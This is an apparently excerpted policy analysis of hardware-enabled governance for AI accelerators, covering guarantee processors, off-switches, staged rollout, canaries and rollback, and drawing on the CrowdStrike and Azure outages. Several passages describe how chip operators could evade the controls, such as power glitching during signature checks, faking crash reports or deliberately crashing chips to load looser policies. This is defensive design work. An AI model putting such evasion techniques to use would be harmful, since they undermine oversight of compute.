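Building a guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace others in frontier AI development. Counting from their April 2025 report, that would be the end of 2028 at the earliest, and only if manufacturers had started work at once. Because they wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, they also consider adding a processor to existing hardware. The processor's position would affect what happened when it crashed.

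A separate governance processor could go in a spare slot on the server and read the accelerator's memory. If the processor froze, the accelerator would probably keep working, so a bad update would do little damage. But the processor would also have little power to enforce a rule, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled operator might feed it false data.

It could instead replace the network card, through which an accelerator exchanges data with others. They consider this promising because other companies might be able to build it without the chip manufacturer. A crash would cut the accelerator off from the rest of its training job. Work that fits on a single server might continue, depending on how that server's accelerators are connected.

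Another option is to replace the server's management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or reinstall its firmware when the main system has failed. Staff would normally use this controller to repair a bad update remotely. If the replacement also ran the governance code, a faulty update could disable both the accelerator and the means of repairing it. The management controller therefore looks like the worst of the three positions, even though it already has the access that a guarantee processor needs.

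### Licences in existing firmware

The quickest way to add operating licences to existing chips would be to change their firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the manufacturer or a regulator could issue the licences, and renew them only after auditors had seen evidence that the operator was following the rules. A manufacturer would have to sign the new firmware. Several companies make the components on an accelerator, so the signer might not be the main designer.

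If the licence check runs on processors that the accelerator already uses for other purposes, a bug in the check could disable functions unrelated to licensing, much as a fault in CrowdStrike's driver crashed the whole operating system on affected Windows computers. A separate guarantee processor would at least keep the licensing code apart from the code for those other functions.

Existing firmware is also easier to attack. An operator could replace the firmware and then briefly disturb the chip's power supply at the moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can wrongly accept the replacement. A government that chose the firmware route because it was quick might therefore get a higher risk of accidental outages and weaker enforcement.

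### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect from physical attack but "creates a single point of failure". Petrie's embedded off-switches would spread the same job over thousands of small circuits, each of which would check licences independently and control some logic that the chip needs. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari sees this redundancy as the design's strength and the lack of a single tamper-proof boundary around all the circuits as its weakness.

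The redundancy makes the control harder to remove, because an attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but it could also make an accidental stoppage more likely. If the chip needed all 10,000 circuits to work, a fault in any one of them could stop it. If each circuit had a one-in-ten-million chance of failing in a year, about 0.1% of chips would stop each year, which is negligible compared with ordinary hardware failures. If the chance were one in 100,000, nearly 10% would stop. A chip could tolerate a few broken circuits, but then an attacker would have fewer to defeat.

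Unlike firmware licences and flexHEG, off-switches cannot receive a faulty program, because their logic is part of the silicon. The only new data they receive is the licence, which can have a short, fixed format that engineers can test thoroughly before they make the chip. However, a design error would last as long as the chip. Each off-switch also holds its public key in permanent memory, so if somebody stole the matching private key, the authority could not replace the public key on chips already in use.

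A cheaper design would use counters that H100 chips already have, which record operations, memory accesses and power use. A licence could set a maximum for each counter. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined operator, because the counters are meant for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and using guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. Starting with counters would also give regulators experience with a system that only reports usage before they rely on one that can stop chips.

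### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

An authority could reduce the harm from a mistaken decision by slowing the chip down instead of disabling it, a penalty known as throttling. If a bad policy halved the speed of a chip used to answer customers' questions, customers would wait longer but still get answers.

Throttling is more disruptive in a large training job, where the chips must finish each step together. Suppose a faulty rule cut 100 chips out of 100,000 to a tenth of their normal speed. The others would have to wait, so a step that usually took 20 seconds could take up to 200. If those 100 chips had stopped completely, the operator's software would have noticed within minutes and could have replaced them with spares. Slow chips might take longer to find because they still respond to health checks. The authority could avoid much of the delay in finding them by requiring chips to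 report when they are throttled.

A chip could also fall back to a low speed when its governance code crashes. If the code stopped resetting its watchdog timer, the timer could cut the speed to 10% instead of restarting the chip. This would be a compromise between failing open and failing closed. After a bad update, small urgent jobs could continue while engineers prepared a repair. An operator would have little reason to crash the code on purpose, because 100,000 chips would then do only the work of 10,000.

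### How close the comparison with CrowdStrike is

Fleet Intelligence and CrowdStrike's sensor have a similar purpose, since both monitor a computer and report to a company. But a guarantee processor would be more like the sensor in the ways that mattered on 19 July 2024, as the table shows. The table's entries for the guarantee processor describe a version that enforces rules and has an update deadline.

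| | CrowdStrike's sensor in July 2024 | Fleet Intelligence | Proposed guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who delivers a change | CrowdStrike sent content to all customers at once | Each operator installs new versions | A group of authorised parties signs it and every chip must install it |
| Whether the owner can delay it | Not for content files | Yes, unless Nvidia sets a deadline | Only until the deadline |
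| What a crash stops | The whole computer | Usually just the agent | Probably the AI chip and the job it belongs to |
| Who gains if it fails | Attackers | Smugglers and their customers | Possibly the chip's owner |

The market for AI chips is more concentrated than the market for security software. When CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers, organisations that used a rival's product carried on working. A company that trains AI models may have only Nvidia's chips. If those chips all needed the same governance code to run and that code failed, the company would have no other chips to switch to.

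AI chips should be easier to repair in some respects than the machines hit by CrowdStrike's update. Those included laptops in people's homes and screens in airports, while AI chips mostly sit in data centres with technicians and spare parts. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. Repairing them by hand at 20 minutes per server would take about 4,200 hours, or three and a half days for 50 people working around the clock. A script that used the servers' management controllers to repair 500 servers every ten minutes could finish in just over four hours.

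Technicians fixed CrowdStrike's crash by starting Windows in safe mode and deleting a file, but a guarantee processor might not allow this kind of repair. An enclosure designed to keep out a hostile government would also keep out a technician trying to repair the processor. The better the designers protected the processor from its owner, the more they would need to rely on automatic recovery. If that failed, the operator might have to replace the whole unit.

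The greatest difference is that CrowdStrike's customers had no reason to invent crashes, whereas an AI company that disliked a new rule might exaggerate or invent problems with it. Suppose an authority paused any update that seemed to crash 1% of chips. A company with 2% of the chips could then block every new rule by falsely reporting that half of its own had crashed. The authority would therefore need to reproduce the fault on its own test chips before calling off an update. Because a real fault would crash more chips while it checked, it might do better to pause the release at the first reports and resume quickly if it could not reproduce the crash.

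## Staged rollout and recovery for accelerator governance code

Suppose an authority governs 1,000,000 AI chips, each with a guarantee processor that enforces the authority's policy. Sixty training jobs use 16,384 chips each, or 983,040 in total, and the other 16,960 chips run smaller jobs. The authority wants to send all the chips a new policy, which may contain a fault that testing missed. This fleet is hypothetical, but AI companies have published how often large training jobs fail, and cloud companies have published how they release changes to their own servers.

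### How many canaries to use

If a fault affects each chip independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* canaries shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that none of them shows it. One canary is enough to catch a fault that affects every chip, but catching rarer faults reliably takes many more.

| Share of chips affected | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
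|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers are too low, because training also stops for ordinary reasons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one a day for every 2,100 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of almost the same rate, one failure every 30 minutes among 100,000 GPUs. But *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, which is about six times as many failures per GPU.

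Suppose one chip in 2,000 fails on an ordinary day, and a faulty policy crashes one more in every 1,000 on its first day. With 3,000 canary chips, the authority would expect 1.5 failures without the fault and 4.5 with it. If it raised the alarm at five failures, it would miss the fault more than half the time, and it would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time when there was no fault. With 10,000 canary chips, it would expect 5 failures without the fault and 15 with it. If it raised the alarm at ten failures, it would catch the fault 93% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

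Ordinary failure rates differ so much between clusters that the authority should compare the canaries with similar chips in the same data centre that still have the old policy. If installing the new policy involves a restart, the authority should restart both groups, because restarting can expose weak hardware.

Sorting failures by cause would help even more. Only 17 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run came from the GPU system processor, which manages the chip and is the nearest equivalent to a guarantee processor. At that rate, 3,000 canaries would have one such failure about every 17 days, so two in one day would be a strong warning. If the faulty policy's crashes all appeared in that category, it would cause at least two about 81% of the time.

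Some faults would appear elsewhere, such as in a chip's speed. A guarantee processor that handled all of a chip's data might slow the chip down, and one slow GPU can slow thousands of others. But a slowdown soon after an update could be a coincidence. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, so the authority might need to watch for several hours before blaming the policy.

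A processor that corrupted data would be even harder to catch. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numerical results to seven servers, and some investigations took days. To find such servers, Meta runs training in a mode where the same input always gives the same output, then compares the results. An authority could run the same calculation under the old and new policies and treat any difference in the results as a fault.

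The formula also assumes that the fault occurs at random. If it instead affects every chip of a model that makes up 0.1% of the fleet, a random sample of 1,000 canaries would miss that model 37% of the time. If the fleet had 40 combinations of model and firmware, the authority could guarantee that the sample included the model by choosing 25 chips of each combination.

Even a well-chosen sample of chips can be too small to trigger some faults. If the policy kept a list of the chips in each job, with room for only 10,000 entries, it would work on 1,000 canaries and fail on the first job with more than 10,000 chips. The policy should therefore go to every chip in one large job soon after it goes to the canaries.

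### How far a fault can spread

In a simple schedule, the authority installs the policy on 0.1% of the fleet, then extends it to 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, a day apart. The table shows how many chips would have the policy when a fault first appeared, assuming the authority stopped the rollout at once. The last column is for a slower schedule, in which the authority waits three days after each of the first two stages and one day after the others.

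| When the fault appears | Chips with the policy, one-day waits | Chips with the policy, longer early waits |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 36 hours after installation | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 hours after installation | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 hours after installation | 500,000 | 10,000 |

The slower schedule takes eight days instead of four. The extra time comes while few chips have the policy, when it is most useful.

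When a fault first appears, most of the chips that have the policy will still be running. If the rollout waits one day between stages and the fault crashes each chip 60 hours after it receives the policy, then when the first 1,000 chips crash, 9,000 others have 24 hours left and 90,000 have 48. A rollback within a day could prevent those crashes. It would not help if the fault depended on the date, as with Mozilla's expired certificate, because all the chips would crash at the same time.

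A delayed fault caused an outage at Microsoft on 29 October 2025. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, relays traffic to customers' websites and many of Microsoft's own products through more than 200 locations. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe three release speeds. New software takes two to three weeks to reach the whole network. Data for blocking attacks goes out daily in stages, with a bake time (a wait to check for problems) of more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings took only 5 to 10 minutes.

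The faulty data was in the third category. It went through every stage and passed every health check because the crash came later, when a background process cleaned up the previous settings. Microsoft then lengthened the rollout of customer settings to about 45 minutes. It also made the software do all its processing immediately, so that a problem with a setting should show up within 10 seconds. The second part of *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft had cut the rollout to about 20 minutes by March 2026.

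Governance code could use the same method to reveal faults sooner. If a chip normally totals its usage at midnight and deletes old records once a week, a canary chip could do both jobs right after installing a policy. The authority would then need to wait a long time only for faults it could not trigger early, such as a slow memory leak.

### Keeping each stage inside a job

Which chips are updated first matters as much as how many, because one failed chip can stop a whole job. If the authority chose its first 1,000 chips at random, each large job would contain about 16 of them, and the chance that a given job had none would be less than one in ten million. If the policy crashed all 1,000, all 60 jobs would stop, leaving about 983,000 chips idle. A 1% stage chosen at random would put about 164 updated chips in each job.

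Random placement also makes rare faults more disruptive. If a policy crashed one chip in 1,000, a 1% stage would have about ten crashes. Those crashes would stop about nine large jobs if the updated chips were spread at random, but only one if the chips were all in the same job.

The authority should therefore round its stages to whole jobs, as in this version.

| Stage | Where the policy goes | Chips with the policy | Large jobs at risk |
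|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small jobs made up entirely of canaries | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | One large job | 17,384 | 1 |
| 3 | Five more large jobs | 99,304 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 more large jobs | 492,520 | 30 |
| 5 | All other chips | 1,000,000 | 60 |

Spare chips would reduce the harm from random placement but not eliminate it. If each operator had enough spares to replace its failed chips and restart its jobs in ten minutes, restarting all 60 jobs would still waste about $490,000 of chip time, at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. If the canaries ran their own small jobs instead, losing all 1,000 for four hours would cost $12,000.

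AI companies already plan maintenance around their computing jobs. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", in which it takes a small group of servers out of service, installs every waiting upgrade and moves on to the next group. Larger groups interrupt jobs less often but leave more capacity idle, so Meta worked out the best size with its AI teams.

A governance update need not cause extra interruptions. At the Llama 3 rate, a large job stops unexpectedly about every three hours, and the operator could install the update during the next stop. A job divided into 20 replicas, like the one Salpekar and colleagues describe, could take the update one replica at a time. If the first replica failed completely, the job would slow by about 5%.

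But updating part of a job means running two versions together. Meta allows this for low-level components such as firmware, but keeps the software inside each job identical. Mixed versions of governance code could cause problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips could refuse to share advanced models with any chip that cannot prove it has a recent enough update. If a new policy applied this rule immediately, the first replica to install it would cut itself off from the other 19. The authority should switch on such a rule only after the rollout has finished.

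The location of each stage matters too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together, a data centre's power use can jump by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. According to Petrie and Aarne, a recent Nvidia chip produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the five jobs added in stage 3 were all at one site and a bad policy stopped them, demand could fall by nearly 100 megawatts almost instantly. Spreading them over several sites would reduce the drop at any one site. Each operator with more than one site should also keep one of them on the old policy until the last stage, so it has somewhere to move urgent work.

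### Following one bad policy

Suppose policy 31 has worked for months, and policy 32 adds a rule that each chip must report what share of the past hour's work was training. The guarantee processor divides the number of training operations by the total number of operations. If the chip has been idle for the past hour, the total is zero, and dividing by zero crashes the processor.

The authority tests policy 32 on the real interpreter, as CrowdStrike now does with every new Template Instance. The test uses chips of every model and firmware version, but all of them are busy, so the total is never zero and the policy passes.

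Each chip then runs its own test. Microsoft added such a test to every Azure Front Door server after the service's outages. An isolated program called the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic, loads each new configuration first, and the main programs load it only if the Food Taster has succeeded. In a drill in January 2026, Microsoft deliberately sent out a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about 5 seconds, and customers' traffic continued normally.

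A guarantee processor could run a second copy of its policy interpreter for the same purpose. In this example, the second copy approves policy 32 because the chip has been busy for the past hour. The second copy would have caught the fault if the authority had also supplied invented test histories, including one with an hour of no work.

Extra hardware would not have caught the fault either. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote on the result. This protects against a hidden backdoor in one processor, but all three would still divide by zero because they run the same instructions.

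The 1,000 canaries install policy 32 at hour 0, and the first large job follows at hour 24. At hour 30 the canaries finish their work and go idle. An hour later, all 1,000 of their guarantee processors crash. Each one restarts, detects that its chip is still idle and crashes again. After three attempts, it loads policy 31, the last-known-good policy, from its own memory.

This works only if the chip still has policy 31. Azure Front Door also kept a last-known-good configuration, but it updated that copy whenever a rollout succeeded. On 29 October the faulty data completed its rollout and replaced the good copy before the crashes began. A chip should therefore keep several old policies and wait perhaps 30 days before it treats a new one as good. Policies are small, so storing several takes little memory. The chip's downgrade protection must also allow it to return to an older policy.

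The authority's server detects the crashes because the canaries stop sending signals. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that an inspector can investigate any that stop. They intend this as a defence against tampering, but it would also reveal crashes. The server cancels stage 3, due at hour 48, without waiting for a person to decide. Meta's system similarly halts a maintenance train when too little spare capacity remains, and automatically removes failing upgrades.

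The 16,384 chips in the large job still have policy 32. They have not crashed because they are busy, but they will if the job pauses for an hour. The authority sends a signed instruction to return to policy 31, and the job keeps running. Without the staged rollout, every chip in the fleet would have had the same fault, and chips would have crashed whenever a job ended.

Recovery can still be slow if the old policy takes a long time to load. Azure Front Door needed about four and a half hours to recover on 29 October because a defect made its servers discard the configurations they had prepared, so they had to process hundreds of thousands again. Microsoft now discards a stored configuration only if it fails a check, and has set a target of ten minutes for full recovery. A chip should likewise store its old policies in a form it can run immediately.

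Suppose ten of the canaries do not recover because the crash damaged their stored copies of policy 31. Each server's management controller restarts its failed canaries into a small recovery program held in permanent memory. The controller then passes this program a signed copy of policy 31, received over a separate management network. Neither the controller nor the recovery program reads policy 32, so neither can crash on it.

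The separate network is important because repair tools often depend on the system that has failed. During the October outage, the technology news site The Stack quoted a Microsoft alert warning that users might be unable to open the Microsoft 365 admin centre. The problem would be worse in Petrie and Aarne's design where all data enters the accelerator through the guarantee processor, because a frozen processor would block its own repair. A second entrance would solve this, but the designers would have to protect it as carefully as the first.

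The authority then corrects the rule and releases it as policy 33, starting again with the canaries even though the change is tiny and the rollout is already late. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident in which paused operating system updates resumed on many network gateways at once. In response, Microsoft plans to make resumed updates go through stages as well.

### False reports and hidden faults

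The canaries in this example really crashed, but owners could invent crashes, so the authority should collect its evidence from the chips and not from their owners. After a crash, the recovery program could sign a short record of the policy number, the place in the code where the processor stopped and the data the processor was using. An owner without the chip's secret key could not forge this record, and the authority could use it to reproduce the crash on a test chip.

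The weakness of attested reports is that an owner can cause genuine crashes. Disturbing the power supply might cause them, but they would probably occur at scattered points in the code, whereas a bug tends to stop every chip at the same point. An owner who found a real bug could also trigger it on purpose, for example by leaving thousands of chips idle for an hour. The authority should still fix that bug, but it could limit the pause in the rollout to the operators whose chips were crashing while it checked how many others were at risk. The records would also reveal when a company's chips were idle, which the company might regard as a trade secret.

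If a chip that crashes under policy 32 goes back to the looser policy 31, its owner may also have the opposite incentive, to prefer the crash and not report it. The authority should therefore count a missing report as a possible failure. A broken network link would then look like a faulty policy, but it would also stop reports from chips at the same site that still run the old policy, which would suggest that the network was at fault.

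### Who gets the new rule first

CrowdStrike's early adopters are volunteers, but few AI companies would volunteer to obey a new restriction before their competitors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state might secretly delay an update until others had installed it, so that it alone could break the new rules. A staged rollout openly gives the same advantage to operators who receive the update later.

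With one-day waits, the advantage lasts four days at most, or about 7% of the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier. That is small enough to tolerate if the authority chooses the order by lottery each time. For a more important rule, each chip could install the policy in its assigned stage but only record what the rule would have blocked. The authority would switch on enforcement once every chip had installed the policy.

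Recording a rule's decisions before enforcing them would also reveal whether the rule would block legitimate work, which a test that looks only for crashes would miss. However, the code that stops a chip would not run during that rollout. Switching it on everywhere at once would recreate the danger that the stages were meant to avoid, so enforcement needs short stages of its own, perhaps over a few hours.

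Letting operators choose an installation date within a window, such as a week, would help a company that was days from finishing an expensive training run. But if the operators of 800,000 chips all chose the last day, most of the fleet would install the policy at once. A limit of 150,000 chips a day would spread those installations over at least six days. Operators could book dates on a first-come, first-served basis, and the authority would assign dates to the rest. The canaries and the first large job could not defer, because everyone else's safety would depend on their results.

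### Agreeing on a reversal in advance

If several states share control of the policy, a rollback may need their approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which every approving state must sign each update, but a majority can extend the life of the current policy. An extension helps when the states cannot agree on a new policy, but if chips have installed a bad one, it only lets them keep it for longer.

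A return to policy 31 might therefore count as a new update and need every signature. If five states each took between 0 and 24 hours to sign, with every time equally likely, the last signature would arrive after 20 hours on average and the third after 12. A state might also refuse to sign. The proposal warns that a state that had bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign updates for everyone else's, which would eventually disable those chips.

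The states could avoid the delay by signing the reversal along with the policy. For 30 days after installing policy 32, a chip would go back to policy 31 if it crashed three times, or if any two of the five states instructed it to. However, an owner could then escape the new policy by crashing the chip deliberately, and two states could undo a policy that all five had approved.

The proposal discusses a similar danger, that a state could secretly extend an old version for use in its own data centres. One suggested remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, to prevent conflicting signatures. The details still need research, but the same device could also make a reversal hard to hide.

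Another approach is to make the fallback less attractive. Instead of returning to policy 31, a chip could load a separate fallback policy that lets existing jobs continue but blocks new ones on more than 1,000 chips. An honest operator could tolerate this for a few days, while an operator that wanted to start a forbidden training run would gain nothing from a crash.

The fallback policy would need to define an existing job carefully. At Llama 3's rate of unexpected stops, a large job has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for a day without one. If the policy treated each restart as a new job, it would halt almost every large job within a day. If it treated restarts as existing jobs, an operator might disguise a new run as a restart.

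A fallback policy would also be easier to correct than the permanent baseline rules that Petrie and colleagues describe. Owners could refuse to install corrections to a permanent baseline, so a loophole in it might last as long as the chip. The states could issue a new fallback policy with every release. Its main weakness is that chips would rarely use it, so faults in it might go unnoticed. Running it on some of the canaries for a day before each release would reduce that risk.

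### A faster track for emergencies

Four days can be too long when operators have found a way to evade a rule, because they can keep using it during the rollout. An emergency schedule could keep the same five stages but start the later ones 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours after the first. A fault that appeared within the first hour would still reach only 1,000 chips, but one that appeared after 36 hours would reach the whole fleet.

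A rough calculation shows when this would be worthwhile. Suppose operators are misusing 50,000 chips, spread evenly across the stages. An average chip waits about 3.4 days for the fix on the normal schedule and about 9 hours on the emergency schedule, so the emergency schedule would prevent about 150,000 chip-days of misuse. But if the fix had a 36-hour fault that stopped each chip for a day, the emergency schedule would stop 1,000,000 chips instead of 10,000. If a day of misuse did as much harm as a day of idle time, the emergency schedule would be better if the chance of such a fault was below about 15%. For a small change that the authority had tested well, the chance should be much lower.

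Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. Because flexHEG's code would be open source, an operator could compare the old and new versions and see what had changed. Two days into the normal schedule, 900,000 chips would still have a flaw that anyone could find, so speed matters more for security fixes than for new rules. The authority could encrypt the fix until most chips had installed it, but then operators and other states would have to accept code they had not checked.

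An emergency track should shorten the waits without skipping the checks. Azure Front Door had another outage on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger one. Its protection system had blocked faulty data, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up, and the data spread beyond the first test sites. The service's availability fell by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now sends even clean-up work through the normal stages. Cloudflare's December outage also began with a change that skipped staged rollout.

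The authority might also be tempted to call ordinary changes emergencies, especially if operators were resisting those changes. The states could require every emergency policy to expire after two weeks unless it had also passed through the normal schedule. They could also limit emergency policies to changing numerical settings, such as the maximum job size, within ranges the authority had already tested. This limit would make a crash less likely, but it would exclude the many security fixes that need new code.
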